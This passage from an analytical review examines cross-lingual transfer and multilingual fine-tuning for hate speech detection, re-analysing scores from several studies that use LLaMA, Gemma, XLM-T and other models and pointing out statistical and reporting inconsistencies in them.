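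### Fourteen languages and 196 combinations

Three European languages provide limited support for general claims. Bokaei and colleagues extended the design to 14 languages: English, French, German and Spanish from Europe; Arabic, Persian and Turkish from the Middle East; Bengali, Hindi and Urdu from South Asia; and Chinese, Korean, Indonesian and Malay from East and Southeast Asia. They fine-tuned a separate LLaMA-3-8B model on each language and tested every model on all 14 test sets. Of the 196 combinations, 14 test a model on the language it was trained on and 182 test transfer to another language. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and averaged the scores.

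Most posts came from Twitter. Where possible, each language had about 9,000 training posts, but Persian had 2,060, Korean 3,065, Malay 3,403 and Hindi 4,171. Posts with any label other than "hateful", such as "offensive", counted as non-hateful.

Most of the test sets are about half hateful, which makes the scores easier to interpret than SGHateCheck's. The exceptions are Urdu, with 30% hateful posts, and Spanish, with 62.5%. On a balanced test set, guessing by coin toss gives a macro-F1 of 50. A model that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 33, because its F1 is 67 for one class and 0 for the other.

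The table compares some of the strongest and weakest pairs with two baselines. The first is in-language fine-tuning. The second is LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-following version of the model, prompted to classify the posts without fine-tuning on hate speech. The last column shows the transfer score minus the second baseline.

| Training → test | Score | In-language | No hate speech fine-tuning | Difference |
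|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu → Hindi | 85 | 85 | 70 | +15 |
| Arabic → Persian | 80 | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| Indonesian → Persian | 79 | 80 | 45 | +34 |
| Urdu → Bengali | 79 | 79 | 58 | +21 |
| Indonesian → Malay | 78 | 78 | 51 | +27 |
| English → French | 78 | 94 | 76 | +2 |
| English → Spanish | 74 | 90 | 79 | −5 |
| English → German | 69 | 90 | 74 | −5 |
| Turkish → Arabic | 58 | 91 | 72 | −14 |
| Bengali → German | 42 | 90 | 74 | −32 |
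| Chinese → Arabic | 38 | 91 | 72 | −34 |

Transfer was strongest from Urdu to Hindi in LLaMA and in the two smaller models Bokaei and colleagues used as a check, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B. The spoken languages are closely related, but shared spelling probably contributed little, because the Urdu posts come from a collection of Roman Urdu, written in Latin letters, while the Hindi posts quoted in the paper are in Devanagari.

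The weakest scores are lower than a coin toss would get, but a model can score this low without having learned something false. On a balanced test, a model that labels a random tenth of the posts hateful scores about 40. One that catches a tenth of the hateful posts and mislabels none of the others scores 44. So a score of 42 for a model trained on Bengali and tested on German could reflect useless guesses, or a reasonable ranking of posts with far too high a threshold for calling them hateful. As with SGHateCheck's Tamil results, the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

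Scores also depend on which language of a pair is used for training. Training on Indonesian and testing on Malay gave a score of 78, while the reverse gave 63. Training on Turkish and testing on Persian gave 66, and the reverse gave 48. In both pairs, the language with the smaller training set gave the lower score when used for training.

### Gains and losses compared with no fine-tuning

The table's last column comes closer to measuring transfer than the raw scores do, but it is an approximation because Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of LLaMA-3-8B and prompted the instruction-tuned version. The language pairs rank quite differently on this measure. English to French has one of the highest raw scores, but the prompted model already scored 76. English to Persian scores only 56, but that is 11 points above the prompted model.

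In the paper, models fine-tuned on one language and tested on another did worse than prompted models more often than they did better. In a sample of 40 transfer pairs for LLaMA, the fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted one in 27, better in 11 and equally well in two. In the complete results for the Gemma models, which cover 182 pairs, fine-tuned Gemma-3 did worse than its prompted version in 114 and fine-tuned Gemma-4 in 136.

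A developer who picks a training language at random is therefore more likely to make a model of this kind worse than better. The large gains are mostly in languages where the prompted LLaMA was weak, such as Persian, Korean, Malay and Urdu. In English, Spanish, French and German, performance had less room to improve and more room to fall.

Some of the gain may also come from a better threshold for labeling text hateful. Nearly all the training and test sets are about half hateful, so fine-tuning on any of them teaches a model how often "hateful" will be the right answer. A prompted model doesn't get this information. On a real platform, where hate speech is rare, that rate would be too high.

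### Whether transfer can beat in-language training

In Bokaei and colleagues' results table, the Persian model scores 80 on Persian, the same as the model fine-tuned on Arabic and one point more than the one fine-tuned on Indonesian. These scores do not support their claim that the Arabic and Indonesian models outperform the Persian one. The Persian test set has 230 posts, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way and the three scores are effectively tied. Averaging over five seeds does not shrink that margin because every run uses the same test posts.

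A tie is still impressive for a model trained without Persian examples, but the comparison is uneven because the Arabic and Indonesian models had more than four times as many training posts as the Persian one.

The in-language scores listed for Persian (80), Hindi (85), Bengali (79) and Malay (78) are identical to the best transfer scores for those languages. The row is headed "Solo-Source TL", where TL stands for transfer learning, so it may show the best result from any single training language, not necessarily the target language. An appendix table gives lower in-language scores for Hindi (80) and Bengali (70). If those are correct, training on Urdu beat in-language training by five points in Hindi and nine in Bengali.

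The complete Gemma results avoid this ambiguity:

| Training → test | Gemma-3: transfer | Gemma-3: in-language | Gemma-4: transfer | Gemma-4: in-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → Persian | 73 | 75 | 75 | 82 |
| Indonesian → Persian | 73 | 75 | 75 | 82 |
| Urdu → Hindi | 82 | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| Urdu → Bengali | 76 | 70 | 80 | 78 |
| Indonesian → Malay | 75 | 71 | 79 | 79 |

Training on another language never helps Persian more than training on Persian itself. Hindi, Bengali and Malay sometimes do gain more from another language, though the advantage shrinks or disappears in the newer Gemma model. Hindi and Malay had much smaller training sets than the languages that helped them. Bengali had as many posts as Urdu, so size cannot explain its result. The Bengali posts may be harder to learn from because they contain more sarcasm and idiom than the Urdu posts.

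The claim about Persian comes from an earlier experiment in *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, in which Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on several languages and measured the F1 for hateful Persian tweets. Training on Indonesian gave 86, Arabic 81, Persian 62 and English 57. But the models did not all have the same task. The Persian model had to sort tweets into hate, violence, vulgarity and neutral, while the Indonesian model only had to separate hate from everything else.

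That difference can have a large effect on scores. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted without examples, had an F1 of 54 for hate when it chose between several categories and 72 when it answered a two-way question. In the 2026 study, every model did a two-way task, and the apparent advantage over Persian training disappeared. Training on Arabic still scored higher than training on English, 80 to 56.

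### What predicts a good pair

To find out why some pairs work better than others, Bokaei and colleagues compared the transfer scores with three properties of each pair. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Property | How they measured it | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic similarity | cosine similarity between lists of the two languages' features, from the lang2vec database | 0.46 |
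| Overlap in period | years that both datasets cover, divided by years that either covers | 0.35 |
| Difference in size | absolute difference between the logarithms of the two hateful training counts | −0.19 |

Similar languages tend to transfer better, but a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, English and Indonesian are about equally similar to Persian by this measure (0.63 and 0.58), but training on English gives a score of 56 on Persian, while training on Indonesian gives 79.

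The p-values make these correlations look more certain than they are. For linguistic similarity, the p-value is below one in a billion, but the calculation treats the 182 pairs as independent observations when they come from only 14 languages, each appearing in 26 pairs. If the Chinese dataset is unusual, all 26 of its scores shift together. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so there are at most 91 different values. A fairer test would shuffle the language names many times and count how often a correlation this strong appears by chance.

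The properties are also hard to separate. The English, Spanish, French and German posts are in related languages and cover the same years, and a single research team compiled them. Good transfer within this group therefore raises the correlations with both similarity and period. The correlation with period is also based on fewer pairs, because the Urdu, Hindi and Chinese datasets lack information on when their posts were written.

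Other studies also found that related languages help, with qualifications. *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection* (2022) found transfer between Indian languages useful when the two belonged to the same family. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, examined 263 languages and three tasks other than hate speech detection, and found that the kind of similarity that mattered depended on the task. Similar syntax best predicted transfer for grammatical analysis, while the number of three-letter sequences shared by the two datasets best predicted it for a simple topic classifier. A single overall measure of similarity may therefore miss the kind that matters most for hate speech detection.

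Blaschke and colleagues also point to the choice of pretraining languages as a factor, which the 14-language study did not measure. Their topic classifier based on mBERT averaged 68.3% accuracy when mBERT's pretraining data included both the training and test languages, 46.5% when it included only the test language, and 36.1% when it included only the training language. Transfer between some pairs in the 14-language study may have been poor because LLaMA was pretrained on little Bengali or Malay text, regardless of how similar the languages are.

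Individual scores also vary more between models than the overall pattern does. Training on English and testing on Korean gave a score of 73 with LLaMA, close to the in-language score of 75, but only 53 with Gemma-3 and 57 with Gemma-4. Any cultural or linguistic explanation for the 73 would also have to account for the lower Gemma scores.

### Explicit abuse and hidden allusions

Bokaei and colleagues then compared posts that a model classified correctly only after training on another language with posts that only the in-language model got right. Detection of open, extreme abuse carried over even between distant languages. The model trained on Persian flagged a French post that wished death on someone and called them a member of a filthy race, and the one trained on Spanish flagged crude Chinese insults against feminists.

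The Spanish model missed a Chinese post that blamed the Yang family for ruining a Tang emperor's reputation. The post used the story to belittle women, which is clear only to readers who know the history. The Korean model did better on posts of this kind. On Bengali posts, the Urdu model missed sarcasm that the Bengali model detected. The Urdu training posts are full of religious slurs, profanity and attacks on named targets, so they contain few subtler examples to learn from.

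Slurs seem to fit both sides of this division. Montariol and colleagues found that slur detection suffers most in transfer, while Bokaei and colleagues count slurs among the signs that helped the Urdu model in Hindi and Bengali. Shared vocabulary probably explains the difference. A death wish uses ordinary words, whose meanings a multilingual model represents similarly across languages. A slur can be an ordinary word with a second, local meaning, or a word that exists in only one language. Neighbouring languages may share it, but distant ones usually do not. The Italian interjections are the reverse case, since they are literally insulting but harmless in local use.

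If most hateful posts in a dataset are explicit, a model can score well on a test with two labels, hateful and not hateful, while missing nearly every hateful allusion.

Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain transfer between some language pairs where linguistic similarity does not. The evidence comes mainly from Persian. Persian, Arabic and Indonesian belong to different language families, but posts in all three often attack people over religion and politics. The English posts in the 2025 study dealt more with ethnicity and sexual orientation. Training on Arabic helped most with religious and political hate in Persian, while training on Indonesian helped most with attacks on professions and with long tweets that mix neutral and hateful passages. Indonesian and Malay posts also share insults, such as "dog" and "devil".

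This remains a hypothesis, as Bokaei and colleagues stress. They read selected examples and did not measure cultural similarity. Topic could also explain the results, since any dataset about religious hate might help with Persian, whatever culture it came from. One table in the paper lists a religious hate speech dataset as the source of the Arabic posts, although another cites a more general dataset. To separate culture from topic, researchers could train on English posts about religion and politics and test whether this works as well for Persian as training on the Arabic posts.

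Some of the examples also raise doubts about what the models had learned. One post counted as a success for Indonesian training is a Malay complaint about car drivers who squeeze motorcycles off the road. It is labeled hateful in its dataset, but it attacks no protected group, so the "correct" answer is wrong under HateCheck's definition. A high transfer score shows that a model's predictions match the test labels, and two datasets can be labeled in similar ways that have little to do with hate speech.

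### A large amount of English

English has by far the most labelled data, so developers may hope to make up for weak transfer by training on more of it. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) tested this in *From Specialization to Generalization* with 36 English datasets containing about 650,000 examples in total. Their model, HIPPO, is a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, fine-tuned to answer questions about each post, such as whether it is hateful or which group it targets.

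Edman and colleagues included a baseline that SGHateCheck lacks, a version of the model without this fine-tuning. They compared it with two other versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on all the data and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from each dataset, at most about 36,000 in total. They kept the instructions in English and changed only the posts and the category names.

In English, the full training raised scores substantially, and similar training helped on most tasks from unseen datasets. In other languages, the fully trained model scored lower than the original on both ordinary classification and Multilingual HateCheck. The lightly trained version roughly matched the original on classification and generally beat it on HateCheck. A little English was enough to teach the model the task, and most of the remaining 600,000 examples improved it only in English.

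The fully trained model correctly classified nearly all the non-hateful HateCheck cases in every language but missed many hateful ones, especially those with slurs. It performed worst in Arabic and Hindi. Edman and colleagues suspect this is because of their different scripts, and they attribute the better results in Chinese to its larger share of the pretraining text.

They attribute the near-perfect results on harmless posts to the model's greater familiarity with such text from pretraining. That cannot fully explain the decline, because the original model had the same pretraining. A threshold that is too high outside English would fit the pattern better. After English fine-tuning, SGHateCheck's models likewise correctly classified 99% of the harmless Malay cases but only 9% of the hateful ones. If the threshold is the cause, a developer could recover some of the loss with a small labelled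 sample in the new language, as Nozza did with about 25 Italian tweets. However, adjusting the threshold would not teach the model to recognize unfamiliar slurs.

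## Training on many languages at once

Developers with labelled posts in several languages can fine-tune one model on all of them. They may hope for better detection in those languages, better transfer to new ones, or both. A score in a training language reflects that language's own examples as well as any help or harm from the others, so developers can measure transfer to new languages only by testing on a language left out of training.

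### Three training languages and seven new ones

Röttger and colleagues tested a model they call XTC on Multilingual HateCheck. They started from XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on tweets, and fine-tuned it on a combined set of 8,100 Italian, 5,670 Portuguese and 4,950 Spanish tweets (6,600 Spanish tweets according to the paper's appendix).

Röttger and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-T on each of the three collections separately, so one can see what pooling added to the macro-F1 on the suite:

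| Test language | Italian only | Portuguese only | Spanish only | XTC (all three) | XTC minus the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New to all four models* | | | | | |
| Arabic | 51.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 59.4 | +8.0 |
| Dutch | 59.9 | 49.5 | 59.6 | 66.7 | +6.8 |
| French | 57.5 | 50.5 | 62.2 | 67.6 | +5.4 |
| German | 62.1 | 46.9 | 59.5 | 68.9 | +6.8 |
| Hindi | 48.2 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 58.1 | +9.9 |
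| Mandarin | 61.8 | 42.7 | 53.2 | 71.5 | +9.7 |
| Polish | 57.5 | 49.2 | 58.2 | 66.2 | +8.0 |
| *In XTC's pool* | | | | | |
| Italian | 53.6 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 69.6 | +15.0 |
| Portuguese | 58.6 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 68.5 | +4.3 |
| Spanish | 60.0 | 50.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 | +5.1 |

Pooling beat the best single-language model in all seven new languages, by 7.8 points on average. This is the clearest evidence for pooling in new languages, but the variety of languages may not be the reason. The pool is two to four times as large as any single collection and covers more target groups. The Italian collection counts only attacks on immigrants, Muslims and Roma as hate speech, and the Spanish one concentrates on immigrants and women, while the suite includes attacks on seven groups in each language. The Italian model scored only 53.6 on the Italian suite, compared with 62.1 on the German one, so unfamiliarity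 with the language was not its main problem. Adding Italian tweets about other groups might have helped it as much as adding the Spanish and Portuguese tweets did.

Pooling changed the score much less on held-out tweets, where the training and test posts cover the same targets. The score rose by 3.1 points in Italian and 0.7 in Spanish, and fell by 2.0 in Portuguese. The Portuguese drop is weak evidence of interference, because the test set has fewer than 600 tweets and the drop corresponds to about a dozen of them.

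Part of the gain on the suite could also come from a better threshold. About 70% of the suite's cases are hateful, so labelling them by coin toss would score 48, and the Portuguese model did little better in any new language. XTC clearly learned more. Its F1 scores for the two classes imply a J of about 0.44 in Mandarin, 0.41 in Spanish and 0.16 in Hindi, if the share of hateful cases is the same in each language. In Hindi it caught about 84% of the hateful cases but also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

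Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works better between related languages, with Mandarin as a surprising exception. French is another exception, because XTC did better in German even though French is the only new language from the same family branch as the three training languages. Röttger and colleagues also point out that XLM-R's pretraining text contains more Mandarin than Arabic or Hindi. The Hindi suite poses a further difficulty because its cases are written in Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari script.

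### A pool without Spanish

In another experiment, pooling gave a new language almost nothing. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, collected sixteen datasets in English, German, Vietnamese and Spanish. They fine-tuned BERT on different combinations and measured macro-F1 on the three Spanish test sets together:

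| Fine-tuning data | Score in Spanish |
|---|---|
| English | 44.0 |
| German | 46.0 |
| Seven English, German and Vietnamese datasets | 45.2 |
| Spanish | 75.0 |
| All sixteen datasets | 76.9 |

About 22% of the Spanish test posts are hateful, so a model that labels all of them neutral would score 43.8. Without Spanish training examples, BERT scored close to that no matter how many other languages it was trained on.

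Dang and colleagues also tried to improve BERT by continuing its pretraining on 2.78 million unlabelled texts from web forums and similar pages, 17% of them Spanish, before fine-tuning it on the same seven datasets. The Spanish score rose only from 45.2 to 47.1, so more exposure to Spanish did little without Spanish labels. The average over all sixteen test sets rose by 1.5 points in the results table, although the paper's discussion gives the gain as 3%.

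Qwen2.5-14B, a much larger model with 14 billion weights, gained far more. Its Spanish score rose from 43.7 to 61.3 after fine-tuning on the seven datasets. This gain meets the definition of transfer because it compares the same model before and after training on other languages. Dang and colleagues set the threshold for these models at the average predicted probability of hate instead of 0.5, which makes a general shift towards one answer a less likely explanation, though macro-F1 alone can't rule it out. They also didn't fine-tune Qwen on English alone, so the gain may have nothing to do with the mixture of languages.

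### Fourteen languages in one pool

Bokaei and colleagues also experimented with pooling, using the same 14 datasets with which they had tested transfer between pairs of languages. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in three ways:

- on all the training sets together, which add up to about 97,000 posts;
- on an equal sample of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful posts from each language, 28,000 in total;
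- on smaller clusters of languages that had transferred well to one another.

The clusters are Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and English, French, Spanish and German. Turkish belongs to none of them.

Apart from its own training posts, all the numbers for each language below are macro-F1 scores:

| Language | Own training posts | Single language | All pooled | Equal samples | Cluster |
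|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
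| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

All 14 languages are in the training pool, so none of these scores measures transfer to a new language. Pooling raised scores by 2 to 5 points in seven languages and lowered them by 3 to 16 in the other seven. The average across all 14 fell by 3.4 points. Equal sampling reduced the average loss to 2.6 points, but Persian still lost 13 points and Malay 15.

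The single-language scores for Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Malay may come from training on whichever language gave the best result, rather than on the language being tested (see the previous section). If we use the appendix's lower scores for Hindi and Bengali, their losses from full pooling shrink to 7 and 4 points. However, the two Gemma models' in-language scores are unambiguous, and these models lost 9 to 14 points in each of the four languages.

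Some figures and claims in the paper's text do not match its results table. The text reports an average gain of 5.62 points from clusters, but the table gives 2.9. The largest gain was 6 points, and only Spanish reached it, so 5.62 cannot be right. The text also reports small gains for most low-resource languages under equal sampling, but in the table the scores for Persian, Malay, Bengali, Hindi and Korean all fall. The averages reported for clusters in the Gemma models, 2.4 and 2.1, match their tables.

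### Interference, imbalance and forgetting

Bokaei and colleagues attribute the losses to imbalance between languages, with the larger datasets outweighing the smaller ones. Interference and forgetting are other possible causes. A short formula helps distinguish them.

At each training step, the model's weights move slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Let g_A be the gradient for language A, the direction in which the error on A would rise fastest, and let p_A be A's share of the batch. After a small step of size η against the gradient of the whole batch, the error on A changes by about

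−η × (p_A g_A·g_A + Σ p_B g_A·g_B)

where the sum runs over the other languages B. The product g_A·g_A is never negative, so A's own examples reduce its error. The product g_A·g_B is positive if learning from B also helps with A, which is transfer. It is negative if the two languages pull the weights in opposing directions, which is interference. Imbalance means that p_A is small, so even mild interference from a great many other examples can outweigh A's own.

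Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. It can affect languages inside or outside the training pool, and comparing the fine-tuned model with its untuned version reveals it.

On that test, forgetting does not explain the fall in Persian. The fully pooled model outscored the prompted LLaMA, which had no fine-tuning on hate speech, by 64 to 45 in Persian, 62 to 51 in Malay, 66 to 58 in Bengali and 73 to 70 in Hindi. These gains were smaller than those from training on a single language. As in the previous section, comparisons with the prompted LLaMA are only approximate, but both Gemma models show the same pattern.

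Imbalance explains only part of the losses. Equal sampling raised Persian's share of the training posts from 2.1% to 7.1%, but the Persian score rose by just 3 points and stayed 13 points below the single-language score. Equal sampling kept 2,000 of the 2,060 Persian posts, so lost Persian data cannot explain the remaining gap.

Bengali is a more complicated case, because equal sampling cut its posts from 9,007 to 2,000, and the missing data alone could explain its lower score after equal sampling. But Bengali scored even lower, 66 instead of 69, when the pool contained all 9,007 of its posts, even though its share of the training data was also larger in that run, at 9.3%. Equal sampling reduced the number of posts in other languages from about 88,000 to 26,000. Hindi likewise rose from 73 to 81 with equal sampling, although it lost half its posts. This pattern points to interference between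 languages. The Bengali difference is small enough to be chance on a test set of 1,002 posts, but it goes the same way in both Gemma models.

The best evidence comes from comparing the equal samples with the Persian cluster. By coincidence, the two runs are nearly identical in size and in how much Persian they contain:

| Training data | Persian posts | All posts | Persian share | LLaMA | Gemma-3 | Gemma-4 |
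|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian only | 2,060 | 2,060 | 100% | 80 | 75 | 82 |
| All 14 languages | 2,060 | about 97,000 | 2.1% | 64 | 62 | 70 |
| Equal samples of 14 languages | 2,000 | 28,000 | 7.1% | 67 | 64 | 73 |
| Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Indonesian | 2,060 | 29,070 | 7.1% | 83 | 78 | 85 |

Persian scored 12 to 16 points higher in the cluster. Its own share of the formula, p_A, was the same, so the difference came from the rest of the training data. LLaMA also scored 80 on Persian when trained on Arabic alone, so adding Persian and twelve other languages to the Arabic posts lowered its Persian score by 16 points.

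This makes interference the most likely cause, but the languages themselves may not be the source of the conflict. The companion datasets also differ in topic, platform and what their annotators counted as hateful. If two datasets give opposite labels to the same kind of post, their gradients will oppose each other even if both are in the same language.

The cluster gains are also likely to be inflated, because Bokaei and colleagues chose the clusters using scores on the same test sets they later used to evaluate them. They acknowledge this and describe the experiment as confirmatory. The bias could explain a gain of two or three points over single-language training, but hardly the 16-point gap between the cluster and the equal samples.

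### Whether script predicts interference

In the fully pooled run, script fits the pattern of gains and losses better than dataset size does. All seven languages that gained are in Latin script, including Urdu, whose posts are romanised. Of the seven that lost, all but Malay are in other scripts. Arabic and Bengali lost despite having as many posts as Urdu. Under equal sampling, every language in Latin script except Malay stayed level or gained, and every language in another script except Chinese lost.

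Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, found a similar effect in pretraining. They trained small two-layer models to predict hidden words, using one million sentences per language, for each of 83 languages and for every possible pair. They defined the interference that language B causes in language A as

I(A, B) = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

Here L_A is the prediction error on A of a model trained only on A, and L_AB is the error on A of a model trained on both. If adding B raises the error on A from 2.0 to 2.2, I is −0.10.

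Every value was negative except one, a slight gain for Bosnian from Croatian. Interference was also asymmetric, as Welsh did little harm to other languages but was harmed by them. Languages that shared a script interfered less with each other, but sharing a language family made no clear difference. Similarity between the languages' sentence vectors did not predict interference either.

Alastruey and colleagues then trained 24-layer models on 20 million sentences per language to see whether the effect persisted. A Greek model classified the intent of requests with 45.8% accuracy. Adding a language that had been relatively harmless in the small models lowered accuracy to 42.7% on average, and adding one that had been harmful lowered it to 40.2%.

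These results concern models that learn languages from scratch, so they cannot directly explain the fall in Persian. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on the languages, and about 97,000 short posts are unlikely to exhaust the capacity of eight billion weights. Training length was also fixed at 10,000 steps for the small models. If the batches were the same size, a model trained on two languages got about half as much training on each, which accounts for some of the measured interference.

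The cluster results are also evidence against script as the main cause. Persian and Arabic gained in a cluster with romanised Urdu and Indonesian, and Chinese gained from Korean, so mixing scripts is not harmful in itself. The Latin-script datasets also have other things in common. For example, English and its European neighbours make up a larger share of LLaMA's pretraining text. Fourteen languages are too few to separate these influences.

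### Leaving one language out

Bokaei and colleagues included one pooled test on new languages, in an appendix. They took each language out of its cluster in turn, fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest and tested it on the missing language. They did this for the three largest clusters:

| Language left out | Trained on | Listed in-language score | Score when left out | Score with the full cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
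| Persian | Arabic, Urdu, Indonesian | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Arabic | Persian, Urdu, Indonesian | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| Urdu | Persian, Arabic, Indonesian | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Indonesian | Persian, Arabic, Urdu | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Urdu | Hindi, Bengali | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Hindi | Urdu, Bengali | 80 | 83 | 90 |
| Bengali | Urdu, Hindi | 70 | 73 | 83 |
| English | Spanish, French, German | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | English, French, German | 90 | 94 | 96 |
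| French | English, Spanish, German | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| German | English, Spanish, French | 90 | 93 | 95 |

Taken at face value, these are the strongest transfer results in the hate speech literature. In ten of the eleven cases, a model with no examples in the test language beat one trained on that language, and the two tied on English. Bokaei and colleagues conclude that each language benefits from a cluster defined without it.

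The numbers are hard to believe, however. In the Persian cluster, all four scores are identical to those with the full cluster, down to the variation between random seeds, which would mean that removing 9,005 Arabic posts made no difference to performance in Arabic. The German result is just as odd. In LLaMA's reported results, English was the best single source for German in the cluster, with a score of 69, yet English, Spanish and French together supposedly gave 93, three points more than training on 9,008 German posts. Gemma-3 reached only 67 to 69 in German from any one of the three languages.

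A copying error in the tables could explain this result, or the test language may have been left in the training data by mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result cannot support the claim that training on a cluster of languages replaces labelled data in a new language.

The Hindi and Bengali results look more plausible, but they do not show that pooling helps. Training on Urdu alone gave scores of 85 in Hindi and 79 in Bengali, and adding the third language of the cluster lowered them to 83 and 73. The paper also gives conflicting in-language scores for both languages, so it is unclear whether training on the cluster beat in-language training in either.

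### Pools in which small languages did not lose

Pooling can help languages with few examples. *AfriHate* (2025) compares training on each of 14 African languages separately with training on all of them together. The pooled model gave the best results in 11 languages and roughly matched the single-language models in most of the rest. The benefit was clearest where the training data had fewer than 200 hateful examples. The F-score rose by 1.7 points in Moroccan Arabic, 4.9 in Yorùbá, 5.7 in Xhosa and 10.8 in Zulu.

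The training and test data covered the same languages, so this gain again comes on top of direct training in each language. But it is the opposite of what happened with Persian and Malay. This may be partly because the African datasets all use the same categories (hate, abusive and neutral), which reduces the chance of contradictory labels, and because AfroXLMR-76L, the best model on average, was pretrained on all 14 languages.

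Dang and colleagues also found no losses from imbalance, although English supplied 58% of their sixteen-dataset pool. When BERT was trained on the pool instead of a single language, its average stayed at 86.6 in English, rose from 71.9 to 74.4 in German and rose from 75.0 to 76.9 in Spanish, which made up only 14% of the pool. Their label scheme merges hate with offensive language in several of the datasets, so the labels may be inconsistent. Still, the result shows that a language can gain from multilingual training even when it supplies little of the data.

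### Eight Southeast Asian test languages

For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng and colleagues tested models before and after fine-tuning on a multilingual collection, which makes forgetting easier to detect. They tested the models in the four languages of SEAHateCheck and the four of SGHateCheck.

The team translated 655 English templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. For Indonesian, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 27 human translations, used it to translate the templates and asked two native speakers to edit the results. For the other three languages, translators worked from drafts from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They first translated one template for each of the 22 functionalities, checked these translations with local experts and used them as examples for the next round of machine translation. Three native speakers per language then reviewed 16,415 finished cases. The team kept the 13,579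 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no problem with the wording.

These are the suite's "gold" cases. A language model wrote additional "silver" cases, but each of the twelve models has the same published baseline scores on those in Malay as in Mandarin. This must be an error, so only the gold results allow a reliable comparison.

Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models with LoRA on 43,913 posts covering all eight test languages, with two English collections used in place of Singlish. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training directly on the test language plus any effect of the other languages, so a gain in Tagalog is not evidence that hate speech detection transfers to Tagalog. Tamil is a borderline case because its training posts come from a collection built for sentiment analysis.

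The changes in F1 below come from subtracting each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards:

| Test language | Training posts | Share labelled hateful | Average change | Models that improved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 5,000 | 50% | +7.5 | 8 of 9 | −0.4 to +15.7 |
| Tamil | 5,000 | 50% | +6.4 | 9 of 9 | +0.3 to +13.0 |
| Vietnamese | 5,000 | 50% | +5.8 | 9 of 9 | +2.8 to +9.1 |
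| Singlish | 10,000 (English) | 50% | +5.1 | 7 of 9 | −3.8 to +11.7 |
| Thai | 5,000 | 42% | +2.6 | 7 of 9 | −5.0 to +8.9 |
| Malay | 3,913 | 39% | +0.7 | 6 of 9 | −6.5 to +6.4 |
| Indonesian | 5,000 | 29% | −1.8 | 3 of 9 | −10.0 to +6.1 |
| Mandarin | 5,000 | 50% | −5.4 | 2 of 9 | −12.0 to +2.3 |

SEA-LION had the largest gain, from 58.4 to 74.0 in Tagalog, and Gemma had the largest loss, from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. Models that started with low scores tended to gain the most. Pangea gained 14 points in Tagalog, which its pretraining had not included.

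In most of the languages, fine-tuning helped models recognise text that quotes or refers to hate speech in order to condemn it, but many models still misclassified more than half of these cases. In Indonesian, the models became worse at detecting implicit insults and hate that depends on an earlier clause, and Ng and colleagues report similar drops in Thai, Malay and Mandarin. They suspect the training posts contain mostly open abuse, which teaches a model to rely on individual words.

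The paper attributes lower scores in Malay, Thai and Indonesian to label imbalance, meaning too few hateful examples in those languages. The imbalance in the 14-language study was between languages. A model that rarely sees the "hateful" label with Indonesian text may learn to use it less often there. The table partly supports this explanation, since results across the three languages get worse as the share of hateful examples falls. But only Indonesian declined on average. Most models improved in Thai and Malay, contrary to the paper's description.

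Mandarin had the worst result even though it had equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful examples, so label imbalance cannot explain that result. Ng and colleagues suggest that the models forgot some of what they knew, or that the training posts did not prepare them for the disguised spellings in the Mandarin tests. However, Gemma gained 11.7 points on the Singlish tests, which also contain disguised spellings.

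The fall below the untuned scores is consistent with forgetting, but the models may instead have learned the wrong rule for this test. The Mandarin training posts come from COLD, whose "offensive" label also covers attacks on individuals that the test suite counts as non-hateful. The nine models' Mandarin scores ranged from 61.7 to 77.0 before fine-tuning and from 58.1 to 66.3 afterwards, with the strongest models losing the most. Scores would converge in this way if all the models had adopted COLD's labelling rule, whatever they knew before.

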